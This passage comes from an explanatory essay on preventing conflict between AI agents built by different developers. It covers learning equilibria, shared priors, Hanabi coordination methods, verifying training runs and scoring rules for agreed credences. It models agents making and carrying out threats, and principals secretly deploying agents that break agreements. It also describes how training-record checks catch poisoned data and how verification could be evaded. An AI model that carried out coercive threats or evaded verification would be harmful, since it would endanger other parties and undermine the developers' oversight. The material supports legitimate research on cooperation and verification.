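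Clifton's definition allows for private information because it uses expected payoffs. But those expectations depend on what the principals think their agents will face, so principals with different priors may disagree about whether a set of algorithms is an equilibrium.

Many sets of algorithms can be equilibria, and some are much better than others. Clifton therefore adds a welfare function, which scores how good an outcome is for the principals as a group. It might add up their payoffs or multiply their gains over what each would get without a deal (Nash welfare). The principals would look for a learning equilibrium with a high score. A suitable welfare function would make the outcome acceptable to all of them, and the equilibrium would give each a reason to keep to it.

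### Why matched algorithms would settle the prior

An algorithm that specifies an action for every history includes any steps that turn that history into a credence. In the threat game, the Target's algorithm determines its credence that the threat is real, and the Threatener's algorithm determines its estimate of that credence. The principals could choose algorithms that make the estimate equal to the credence, for example by having both agents apply the same rule to public data. The two values would then fall on the same side of the threshold, so the Threatener would never have to carry out a threat.

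The agents' credences don't strictly have to match, as long as the Threatener can predict the Target's. To do that, the Threatener needs to know both the Target's algorithm and everything the Target has observed.

### Choosing the same equilibrium

Agents with no private information can still clash if each expects a different equilibrium. Clifton calls this the equilibrium selection problem and illustrates it with an infinitely repeated, asymmetric version of Chicken. If only agent 2 yields, agent 1 gets 5 and agent 2 loses 1. If only agent 1 yields, agent 2 gets 2 and agent 1 loses 1.5. If neither yields, both do worse than in either of those outcomes.

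By always yielding, agent 1 can make sure of at least −1.5 per round and agent 2 of at least −1. Any achievable averages above those figures can be an equilibrium, because each agent can threaten a long punishment if the other departs from the plan. If the agents use only the two outcomes in which one of them yields, three reasonable rules lead to very different plans:

| Rule | Rounds in which agent 1 stands firm | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
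|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | All | 5 | −1 |
| Highest product of gains over the guaranteed payoffs | Every second round | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Equal payoffs | 7 in every 19 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Suppose one developer trains agent 1 to alternate, while another trains agent 2 to equalise payoffs by standing firm in 12 of every 19 rounds. If both keep to their plans, they clash in 12 of every 38 rounds. Two agents that both want to alternate will still clash every second round if each starts by standing firm, so the principals have to agree on more than a welfare function.

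Neither agent in this example is uncertain about the other's payoffs, so a common prior over those payoffs would not help. But in the earlier dispute over whether to fight or yield, the agents fought because their priors differed. Principals would need to solve both problems.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested the equilibrium problem with trained agents. In one of its games, both agents had to pick the same option to get any reward. One option gave them 4 and 1, which is the higher total, and the other gave them 2 each, which is more equal. Agents trained separately cooperated much less than agents trained together if they were trained on different welfare functions, but did only slightly worse if they were trained on the same one. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma,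 separate training usually did no harm.

In a more complex game, some agents punished the other for cheating when it was actually trying to reach a different fair outcome. Stastny and colleagues therefore built agents that accept several welfare functions and switch when they notice the other agent using a different one. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only if they had no welfare function in common. However, a flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up adopting the inflexible agent's welfare function, so each principal has some reason to make its own agent inflexible.

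### Why sharing a training method is not enough

Clifton uses "learning algorithm" to mean everything the finished agent would do after deployment, whereas in machine learning the term usually means a training procedure. Agreeing on the agent's behavior is much harder than agreeing on a training procedure. Two developers can use the same procedure and still produce agents that behave differently, partly because the random seeds differ.

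This can happen even when the agents want exactly the same thing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis et al., 2021) discusses a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. Agents trained together learn to use an arbitrary one of the nine. If two developers each train a pair this way and then swap partners, the new partners will match only about one time in nine. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

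An earlier method, other-play, trains agents to find solutions of this kind. Treutlein and colleagues prove that it can still leave several equally good but incompatible solutions. Developers then also have to agree on how to break ties, which is the kind of arbitrary agreement the method was meant to avoid.

Developers can't directly write a prior into a neural network. Torges writes in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that they would more realistically coordinate on the reward structure, the training environments, or the instructions for people who rate the agents' bargaining. Coordinating on these would make the agents more alike but wouldn't guarantee that they have the same credences, so developers would still need to test the finished agents against each other.

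### How much to coordinate

Clifton considers three degrees of coordination between principals. They could build a single agent that acts for all of them, which would remove bargaining between agents. They could deploy separate agents with fully matched algorithms. Or they could agree only on procedures for the most dangerous encounters, covering how to judge whether a proposal is fair, how to punish an agent that rejects a fair deal, and how to form credences about private information. The last option requires the least from the principals, but their agents could still clash in encounters that neither side recognised as dangerous.

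Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether priors and equilibria were the best way to describe the problem. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah argued that the main issue is that an agent may not know who its partner is, even though its best action depends strongly on this. Shah also pointed out in discussion that principals who could make two agents identical could deploy one instead. Shah worried that work on ideal Bayesian agents would produce solutions that fail with real agents.

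Michael Dennis, one of Treutlein's co-authors, replied that people may want many agents, so that there is no single point of failure and no one principal holds all the power. Principals may also be unable to coordinate on every situation their agents could meet, and then the agents would know a lot about each other but not enough. Clifton answered that principals can at least coordinate on the features of their agents that matter most for bargaining. He added that the formal treatment shows the problem persists even when every agent reasons perfectly.

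Shah also argued at first that two agents can't both have well-defined Bayesian beliefs about each other, because each would then have beliefs about itself. He dropped the argument after Dennis pointed out that game theorists avoid this problem by giving all the agents beliefs over one set of possible worlds, where each world includes what each agent remembers. The agents must share that set of worlds, but they can have different priors over it.

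Shah's description seems to fit current language models better, since their choices depend on more than their stated credences. But the prior selection problem remains. If two principals can't agree to build one agent, they still have to decide what each agent should assume about the other.

### Whether developers would agree

Torges argues that developers are better placed to solve these problems than the agents they build. Any choice of prior or equilibrium favours someone, so agents that tried to agree on one later would have to bargain over it, and that bargaining could fail too. But developers don't yet know whom a given choice will favour.

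Suppose two developers must choose between two standards. Each standard favours a different developer, giving that developer 3 and the other 2, and failing to agree is worth nothing to either. If both know which standard favours them, they may hold out for it. If each thinks either standard is equally likely to favour it, both standards have an expected value of 2.5 to each developer, so neither has a reason to hold out. This advantage of agreeing before deployment will shrink as developers learn more about how their agents bargain.

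The order in which developers act also matters. If one deploys first, the other's best option is to adapt to that choice. If they deploy at about the same time, neither can see what the other has chosen. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may tolerate some conflict, hoping the other will give way. Torges concludes that in this simple model agreement is nearly guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, in which case the leader may be able to dominate anyway.

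Torges thinks a joint system would be safer than several compatible ones, because it would remove bargaining between AI systems and be harder to back out of. But it would be difficult to run, and Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem. Rivals usually adopt common standards instead. Antitrust law may limit both approaches.

Developers could also make their agents more compatible without a full agreement. Torges suggests training environments or tournaments in which different companies' systems meet, and rules that require developers to test new systems against existing ones before release. But such rules might encourage developers to rush, since later systems would have to adapt to the first.

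Leading US developers now have a forum where they could discuss such standards. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed a White House accord on AI that commits them to meet regularly on safety standards. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that nothing in the accord is legally binding or changes the companies' commercial incentives. The milestones announced so far cover issues such as models gaining unexpected access to computer systems, and none deals with how the companies' agents would bargain with each other.

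### Gains from secretly departing from the agreement

Torges expects an agreement on compatible features to be largely self-enforcing, because a developer that breaks it makes its agent clash with the others. This is true if the developers only need their agents to make matching choices. The agreement may not be self-enforcing when an agent has private information, as in Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, where player 2 gains by pretending to be in a different game and player 1 can't tell.

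The agreement can also fail if a principal doesn't believe the agreed credence. Suppose the principals agree on a rule that puts the chance of a Commitment type at 0.6, so the Target will give in and lose 5. The Target's principal privately thinks the chance is 0.3, so it secretly deploys an agent that always refuses, expecting to lose only 3. But a Commitment-type Threatener still expects the Target to give in, so it commits, then carries out the threat when the Target refuses.

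The Target would do even better if its refusal were public, because the Threatener would then have no reason to threaten it. Verification therefore removes the surprise that leads to an executed threat, but it doesn't by itself give the Target's principal a reason to keep the agreement. The other principal also needs a way to respond to a breach, such as ending other forms of cooperation.

### Verifying how a model was trained

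To check another principal's agent, a principal needs to establish that the finished model results from the declared starting weights, data and settings, and that the answers come from that model and not a substitute. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) defines these two requirements separately.

Developers can already keep signed records of how they trained a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what these records can include, such as the data, code, hyperparameters and random seeds, and ties each record to the exact model file. The signature shows who made the record and which file it describes, but a dishonest developer can sign a false record.

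Cryptographic proofs could offer much stronger assurance, in some cases without revealing the data. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced a single answer, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and it often involves randomness. According to *OVIG* (2026), current proof systems require too much computation and are too difficult to use routinely on large models. The main alternative is to replay parts of the training run and compare the results.

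In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) greatly reduced the computation this kind of check needs. Their system records a fingerprint of the data and weights at every update, in a chain that breaks if the trainer later alters it. It then replays a random sample of updates to see whether they match the declared procedure. It slowed training by at most 19% in a run with a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. By replaying 1% of updates, it caught nearly all data tampering large enough to meaningfully poison a model.

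Random checks are more likely to catch large departures from the agreed algorithm than small ones. If the only safeguard were replaying a random 1% of updates, a trainer that falsified one update would have a 1% chance of being caught, while one that falsified 300 would have about a 95% chance.

The fast version of this system relies on a sealed program that runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't modify or imitate this program, but a rival government determined to cheat might manage to. The verifier also needs the finished model, which a rival verifier could use to look for ways to exploit the agent. A trusted auditor could hold both models instead, but it would still have to test how they bargain, because proof that a developer followed a training procedure doesn't show which credences the procedure produced.

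Verification between countries is less developed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six approaches, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programs. They conclude that countries could probably evade the methods based on chips and monitoring devices until research advances substantially. Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that many agreements could likely be verified even at short notice, given enough political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (November 2026) argue that verification could expand what the two countries can cooperate on.

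Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A principal could probably change how a finished agent responds to threats with a short round of fine-tuning, which needs far less computing power and would be easier to hide. Agreed procedures for high-stakes encounters might be easier to check than a whole training run, because the principals could publish them as a short program and keep their models secret. The principals would still have to show that their agents follow the program when it requires them to accept a bad deal.

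## Forming credences from shared public data

A program that two principals publish for high-stakes encounters could be very short, because it might only have to compute one credence. Clifton proposes that both agents use an agreed function of the data they have both observed. In the threat game, if $D_t$ is that data at time $t$ and $f$ is the function, then

$$p_{Ta} = p_{Th} = f(D_t)$$

The Target uses the result as its credence that the Threatener is a Commitment type, and the Threatener uses it as its estimate of that credence. Because the two numbers match, a Threatener that knows the Target's threshold won't make a threat that the Target will refuse. This requires much less agreement than matching the agents' entire algorithms.

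### What the agents must have in common

Suppose the data are earlier threats by similar agents that met with a refusal, and $h$ of the $n$ threateners turned out to be committed. A simple function is

$$f = \frac{1+h}{2+n}$$

which starts at 0.5 and moves towards the observed share. If five of six threateners were committed, it gives 6/8, or 0.75.

The agents need the same data. Suppose three of five threateners were committed, so the function gives 0.57. If the Target never heard about two of the committed ones, it counts one in three and gets 0.4. The Threatener, using all five cases, expects the Target to give in, but the Target refuses.

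The Threatener also needs to know that the Target uses the function. If it expects the Target to rely on a different prior, it can still make a threat that the Target will refuse.

More complex encounters may require common knowledge of the whole situation. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that research on coordinating with unfamiliar partners usually assumes such knowledge, although agents rarely have it in complex settings. They trained agents on many versions of a problem and showed them only noisy descriptions of each. These agents coordinated well with new partners, which suggests that small differences between two agents' data need not prevent coordination, at least when the agents share a goal, as these did.

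### A coordinator that sees only common information

Engineers face a similar problem when several controllers run one system, such as a power grid, and each has information the others lack. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) solves it by introducing a hypothetical coordinator.

At each step, controller $i$ has a private observation $Y_t^i$, a private memory $M_t^i$ and access to a shared memory $C_t$. The coordinator sees only the shared memory, so it can't tell a controller exactly what to do. It instead gives each controller a prescription $\Gamma_t^i$, a rule that assigns an action to everything the controller might privately know:

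$$U_t^i = \Gamma_t^i(Y_t^i, M_t^i)$$

The coordinator also keeps a belief $\Pi_t$, which gives the probability of every state of the system and every combination of private information. When the controllers add new data $Z_t$ to the shared memory, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

$$\Pi_{t+1} = \eta_t(\Pi_t, Z_t, \Gamma_t)$$

The update depends on the prescriptions because the same action reveals different information under different rules. If a controller's rule is to close a valve only when its private gauge reads high, closing the valve shows everyone that the gauge read high.

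No one has to build the coordinator, because its belief and prescriptions depend only on the shared memory, and every controller can work them out and follow its own part. Nayyar and colleagues prove that any strategy for the coordinator has a counterpart for the separate controllers with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The method also makes it easier to search for a good strategy. In an example with two controllers, where every observation and action has two possible values, there are 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common observation separately and compare 16 pairs of rules for each, or 32 in all. According to *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), engineers had already used variations of the approach for particular patterns of sharing, such as controllers that learn each other's states after a delay.

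Agents can share a public credence and still act on private evidence, as long as everyone knows the rule each agent follows. But the coordinator starts from a known joint distribution over the state and everyone's observations, which amounts to a common prior. The controllers also share data under a fixed protocol and have the same objective, so none of them has a reason to hide data or ignore its prescription.

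### Public beliefs in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is a standard test for agents that must infer what their partners know. Players try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees the others' cards but not its own, and can give a limited number of hints. To give a hint, a player names a colour or number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand.

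Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Hanabi agents that use a public belief:

$$\mathcal{B}_t = P(f_t^{\text{pri}} \mid f_{\le t}^{\text{pub}})$$

Here $f_t^{\text{pri}}$ is the players' private information and $f_{\le t}^{\text{pub}}$ is everything that all of them have seen so far. Each agent computes the belief independently with the same algorithm and gets the same answer. As in the coordinator's method, a network whose only input is public information selects a rule for the player whose turn it is. When that player acts, everyone rules out the hands for which the rule would have produced a different action. The network selects rules partly at random, so the agents share random seeds before the game to ensure that they all get the same rule.

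In two-player games, the agents averaged 24.174 points and got a perfect score almost 60% of the time. They developed conventions that gave hints extra meaning. For example, a hint of red or yellow meant that the partner's newest card was safe to play, and the partner played it next over 80% of the time. Roughly 40% of the agents' information about the hidden cards came from conventions like this, and the rest came from card counts and the literal content of hints.

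Even in Hanabi, the public belief is too large to compute exactly, because two players can start with about 60 trillion combinations of hands. So the agents treat the cards as roughly independent and estimate probabilities from thousands of sampled hands. Principals that wanted identical credences in a complicated dispute would likewise have to agree on the approximations and even the random numbers used for sampling.

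### Off-belief learning

The public belief is accurate only if the agents follow the rules it assumes. An agent that took the hint of red literally would not know to play its newest card. Agents that learn conventions together often have this problem. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) reports that an earlier type of Hanabi agent averaged 23.97 points with copies of itself but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs.

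Their alternative, off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had made them, while assuming that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $\pi_0$ chooses moves at random, a partner's choices say nothing about what the partner knows. The agent is left with what Hu and colleagues call the grounded belief:

$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau \mid \tau^i) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o_t^i \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_t P(o_t^i \mid \tau')}$$

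where $\tau$ is a possible history of the game, $\tau^i$ is what agent $i$ has seen of it, and $o_t^i$ is the agent's observation at time $t$. This is Bayes' rule without any term for how likely the partner was to choose its moves.

A small game shows the difference. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light for free or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Agents that train together learn a code for the light, but different training runs settle on opposite codes, so pairs from different runs score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Off-belief agents give up the 5 points to reveal the pet, and so score 5 with any partner trained in the same way.

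Hu and colleagues prove that each $\pi_0$ leads to exactly one $\pi_1$, once the developers fix a setting for how random the policy should be. Two developers who agree on $\pi_0$ and this setting should therefore get agents that interpret moves identically. The developers can repeat the process with $\pi_1$ as the new $\pi_0$. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, and so on.

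Researchers have since improved on the 2021 scores. In two-player Hanabi, the averages are:

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 (2021) | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 (2021) | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Off-team variant of off-belief learning (2022) | Not reported | 24.30 |
| Standard training, small bonus for randomness (2025) | 24.51 | 15.45 |
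| Standard training, larger bonus for randomness (2025) | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The 2025 results come from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues' *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They used an ordinary learning method but gave agents a larger bonus than usual for keeping their choices random during training. They prove that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy. However, that policy can be poor. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the agents needed such a large bonus that they could hardly learn to play. In a version of the pet game where revealing the pet lowers the payoff by 8, Alice ended the game for a payoff of 1 even though revealing would have earned 2.

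The agents in each of these pairings differed only in their random seeds, whereas two developers would also write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether different implementations affect other-play, the earlier method for avoiding arbitrary conventions. Pairs of Yokai agents averaged 4.89 points when they came from the same implementation and 4.85 when they came from different ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers created all 22 implementations themselves and discarded half because their agents played poorly. They did not test off-belief learning.

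Ignoring what a partner's choices reveal can waste a lot of evidence. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often the cards that Hanabi players chose should have failed, given only the visible cards and the literal content of hints. Human pairs failed on 5.3% of plays, which was 26.2 percentage points below the calculated rate. Playing the card that looked safest on the literal evidence would have failed 15.6% of the time. The players came from a site whose community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap between calculated and actual failure rates. For off-belief agents, that gap grew from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth.

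An agreed function can use the evidence in an opponent's choices only if the principals also agree on how to interpret those choices. In the threat game, a random starting policy favors the Target. A random agent would threaten equally often whatever its type, so a level 1 Target learns nothing about its opponent's type from a threat and is more likely to refuse.

Off-belief learning is also designed for agents that share a goal and take turns. Hu and colleagues leave games with conflicting interests to future work. If players move simultaneously, developers have to impose an artificial order to get a unique policy, and the order can change the result. Agents that follow the agreement may still do badly with outsiders. The level 4 agents scored 16.76 with an agent trained to imitate people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) found that current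 methods still had significant difficulty with human-like partners.

### When private evidence contradicts the agreed figure

Hanabi players share a score, so they have no reason to ignore an accurate public belief, but a Target may have a reason. Suppose the public record shows that five of six threateners were committed, and the agents agree on a credence of 0.75 that the current Threatener is committed. The Target also has an informant who is right 90% of the time and reports that the Threatener is bluffing. This report is nine times as likely if the Threatener is a Non-Commitment type, so the Target's odds of commitment drop from 3:1 to 1:3, and its private credence drops to 0.25.

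With the payoffs used earlier, the Target loses 5 by giving in. At the agreed credence, it would lose 7.5 on average by refusing, so it should give in. On its own evidence, it would lose only 2.5 on average by refusing. The Target will therefore refuse unless breaking the agreement would make it lose more than another 2.5, for example through lost trade with the Threatener's principal. When it refuses, there is a one in four chance that the informant was wrong and the Threatener carries out the threat.

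If bluffing is free and both types always threaten, the informant will report a bluff 30% of the time. The two policies open to the Target then compare as follows:

| | Always follow the agreed credence | Refuse when the informant reports a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Target's average payoff | −5 | −4.25 |
| Threatener's average payoff | 5 | 3.35 |
| Threats carried out | None | 7.5% |

A coordinator that wanted the highest total would tell the Target to ignore the informant, but the Target does better by listening. Telling the Threatener about the informant wouldn't prevent the executed threats either. A Commitment type would know that the informant mistakes it for a bluffer only 10% of the time, so it would expect 4.3 from a threat and still make one.

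The Threatener might not be able to prove that the Target broke the agreement. Anyone can check that the function gives 0.75, but the Target's decision also depends on its threshold. If the Target claims that it would lose 8 by giving in, instead of 5, its implied threshold is 0.8, which is above 0.75, so its refusal looks legitimate. The principals would also need to agree on the payoffs, or directly on when the Target should give in.

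Before the Threatener commits, the Target could do better still by proving what the informant said. The informant's report would then become part of the public data and lower the agreed credence to 0.25. A Commitment type would see that its threat would fail, and the Target would lose nothing. But the Target wouldn't want to publish a report that the Threatener is committed, and publishing any report might expose the informant. The function would therefore have to specify what to infer when an agent that may have private evidence stays silent.

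### Estimates from a third party

The principals could instead ask a third party they both trust to make the estimate. Clifton suggests this for two countries that disagree about their chances in a war or about the prior over each other's strength. The third party would use public data and announce its estimate to both sides, so they would have the same figure even if their own records differed. It could also keep its method secret to make the data harder to manipulate. Clifton adds that each side's costs of fighting are likely to be private as well, and that agreeing on a prior over those may be especially unrealistic.

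Wanting peace isn't enough to make a third party trustworthy. In the threat game, any estimate that both agents accept will prevent an executed threat, but the Target pays 5 if the estimate is 0.51 and nothing if it is 0.49. A mediator that cared only about preventing harm would have no reason to prefer the accurate estimate, and both sides would have a reason to pressure it. A Target with an informant would also be as tempted to ignore the mediator's estimate as it was to ignore the function's.

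### Replacing a fight with a simulation

In Powell's simulated conflict, two countries that agree on their chances in a war let a trusted simulator award the territory, so both avoid the losses of fighting.

If the countries disagree, a simulator may not help. Suppose the territory is worth $d$ to each country and a war would cost each of them $c$. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two countries' credences that the first would win, and $p_s$ the probability that the simulator gives. Both prefer the simulation to a war only if

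$$p_1 - \frac{c}{d} \;\le\; p_s \;\le\; p_2 + \frac{c}{d}$$

With a territory worth 100, costs of 10 each and credences of 0.7 and 0.4, the first country wants a $p_s$ of at least 0.6 and the second will accept at most 0.5. No value satisfies both, just as no payment satisfied both parties to the lawsuit.

The simulator can narrow this gap if the countries treat its result as evidence. Suppose it gives 0.55 and each moves its credence halfway towards that figure. Their credences become 0.625 and 0.475, and both now prefer the simulation to a war.

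Agreeing before anyone runs the simulator would also help, because each country then expects an accurate simulator to confirm its own view. The first expects 70 from the simulation and 60 from a war, while the second expects 60 and 50, so both agree to use the simulator. Principals that disagree about a credence could similarly agree on a function before applying it to the data, if each trusts it to be accurate.

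The hard part is getting the loser of the simulated war to accept the result, because it gets nothing and may expect to do better by fighting a real one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Here, the countries can agree on fair odds but still need some assurance that the loser will hand over the territory.

### Manipulating the record and choosing the function

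If a credence depends on public data, each side has a reason to tamper with that data. Suppose one of three past threateners was committed, so the simple function gives 0.4. A Threatener could carry out two trivial threats against unimportant counterparts, which would change the record to three in five and raise the credence to 0.57. Those two small losses could win the Threatener a payment of 5. A Target's allies could likewise stage bluffs to lower the credence. Signed records wouldn't reveal that the parties had staged these events.

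The principals could give more weight to high-stakes cases or exclude threats between related parties, but they would have to agree on those rules and on how the function behaves when there is little data. The simple function adds one committed threatener and one bluffer to the observed record. If it instead added nine committed threateners and one bluffer, the record of five in six would give 0.875. If it added one committed threatener and nine bluffers, the same record would give 0.375 and the Target would refuse. The principals would also have to decide whether to count only this agent's threats or those of every agent from the same developer.

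Choosing the function can therefore restart the argument about the credence, which is the regress Clifton warns about. But principals need to choose the function only once for many disputes, and as with other standards, agreement should be easier before they know whom a choice will favour. A principal that expects mostly to receive threats will still want a function that gives low credences. The principals could narrow the choice by testing how well each function fits past data, but then they would have to agree on how to measure the fit.

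## Agreeing on a loss function for fitting credences to data

A loss function measures fit by scoring how badly a credence matches the data, with lower scores for closer matches. Clifton suggests that the principals agree on a loss function $L$ in advance. In a high-stakes encounter at time $t$, both agents then use whichever credence has the lowest loss on the public data $D_t$:

$$p_{Ta} = p_{Th} = \arg\min_{p}\, L(p, D_t)$$

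As with an agreed function, the agents can differ in design, training and reasoning, as long as both use the result of this calculation when it applies. Unlike with an agreed function, the principals don't need a separate formula for each kind of credence, because the same loss function can score credences about whether a threat is real or whether a plaintiff will win. The agents also don't report their credences, so the Target can't gain by understating one, which it could do when the agents averaged their reports.

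### Squared loss, log loss and proper scoring rules

Let $p$ be an agent's credence that an event will happen, and let $y$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Squared loss, also called the Brier score, is $(p-y)^2$. Log loss is $-\log p$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. At a credence of 0.8, squared loss is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and log loss is 0.22 if it happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. Squared loss never exceeds 1, but log loss grows without limit as the credence in what actually happened approaches zero.

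Both loss functions are strictly proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true credence, and strictly proper if every other report gets a worse one. Such rules can also fit models to data. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that minimising log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the most popular way of estimating probabilities.

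Suppose that $h$ of $n$ past threateners were committed, and the agents want a single credence $p$ for all such cases. The average loss is

$$\frac{h}{n}\,L(p,1) + \Big(1-\frac{h}{n}\Big)L(p,0)$$

This is also what a forecaster with a true credence of $h/n$ would expect to lose by reporting $p$. Under a strictly proper rule, that forecaster does best by reporting $h/n$, so the fitted credence is the observed frequency. If 5 of 20 threateners were committed, every strictly proper rule gives 0.25, and the principals have no reason to argue about which one to use. (An improper rule can give something else. Absolute loss, $|p-y|$, gives 0 for the same record, simply because most of the threateners were bluffing.)

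### When the choice of rule matters

The rules agree in this example because the credence can take any value. A model usually restricts the possible values, and strictly proper rules can differ on which of two imperfect credences is better.

Suppose the principals have agreed to consider only two models of the threateners, one that puts the chance of commitment at 0.02 and another that puts it at 0.55. With 5 committed threateners in 20, the average losses are:

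| Credence | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.240 | 0.993 |
| 0.55 | 0.278 | 0.748 |
| 0.25 (not allowed) | 0.188 | 0.562 |

Squared loss selects a credence of 0.02, and log loss selects 0.55. In the threat game, where the threshold is 0.5, the Target refuses at 0.02 and gives in at 0.55. If the Threatener uses log loss and the Target uses squared loss, the Threatener can end up carrying out the threat even though both agents have the same data and the same two models.

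Squared loss selects 0.02 because 0.02 is closer to 0.25. Log loss heavily penalises a model that gives a 2% chance to something that happened five times, so it selects the other model, under which the whole record is about 134 times as likely. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that log loss generally favours forecasts that err towards more uncertainty. The spherical score, also strictly proper, favours forecasts that err towards less uncertainty and would select 0.02 here.

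More data of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement. The average loss depends only on the share of committed threateners, so 5,000 in 20,000 would give the same two answers. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. But if one of the allowed models is exactly right, fitting with any strictly proper rule will recover it given enough data, according to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025).

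Few principals would allow only two values, but an ordinary simplifying assumption can have the same effect. Suppose they assume that agents commit to large threats ten times as often as to small ones. In the data, agents committed to 2 of 100 small threats and 6 of 10 large ones, so the true ratio is probably higher than ten. For the next large threat, squared loss gives a credence of 0.56 and log loss gives 0.45, again on opposite sides of the threshold. Log loss gives more weight to errors about rare events, so it fits the small threats more closely and the large ones less closely. If the principals fitted the two rates separately, both losses would give 0.6.

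The choice of scoring rule can also affect what a language model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events, changing only which of five strictly proper scoring rules they used. On 965 new questions, the copies trained on squared loss and log loss had nearly equal average squared losses, 0.1648 and 0.1653. The copy trained on a rule that concentrates on errors near 0.5 had an average squared loss of 0.1731 and more than twice the calibration error of the copy trained on log loss. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the differences. Average scores can also hide differences on individual questions.

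### Sparse data and hidden priors

The principals could avoid arguing about the rule by choosing a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. But a flexible model needs a lot of data, and high-stakes encounters may be rare.

Suppose the record contains only three threats, all of them bluffs. Every strictly proper rule then gives a credence of 0. A Target that used this figure would refuse any threat, however terrible, because of three cases. The simple function used earlier adds one imaginary bluff and one imaginary committed threat, so it gives 0.2. Statisticians call this smoothing, a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting a small sample too closely. A Bayesian who initially considered every rate of commitment equally likely would also arrive at 0.2. So principals who agree on the imaginary cases have in effect agreed on a prior.

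Another common convention adds half a case of each kind, which gives 0.125. If the Target would lose 1.5 by giving in and 10 if the Threatener carried out the threat, its threshold would be 0.15. It would give in under the first convention and refuse under the second, though statisticians treat both as neutral starting points. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such priors can give conflicting advice when an event has never occurred, and recommends using any real information available. The statistician Harold Jeffreys, who devised a well-known rule for choosing priors, came to think that people should choose them by convention rather than treat them as unique descriptions of ignorance. Choosing by convention would suit principals who mainly need their agents' priors to match.

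Being cautious doesn't avoid the choice, and the same paper warns that it can backfire. If more than 63% of threateners were committed, three bluffs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so a cautious agent might use 0.63 as an upper limit. A Target with a threshold of 0.5 would then give in even though every threat it had seen was a bluff.

Log loss can be infinite, so developers sometimes cap it, and the way they do so can also change the fitted credence. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that treating any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001 makes the rule improper. Suppose 2 of 1,000 threateners were committed. Ordinary log loss gives a credence of 0.002, but the capped version gives 0, because the penalty for being wrong twice is now too small to outweigh the benefit of being certain about the other 998. Restricting the credence to between 0.001 and 0.999, as Turtel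 and colleagues did, avoids this problem for any rate within that range.

A neural network's hidden prior is harder to find. Developers regularise a network by penalising large weights or stopping training early, and neither choice shows what credences the network will assign to Commitment types when it has few examples. Like any prior, these choices usually matter less as data accumulate.

### Choosing the models and the cases

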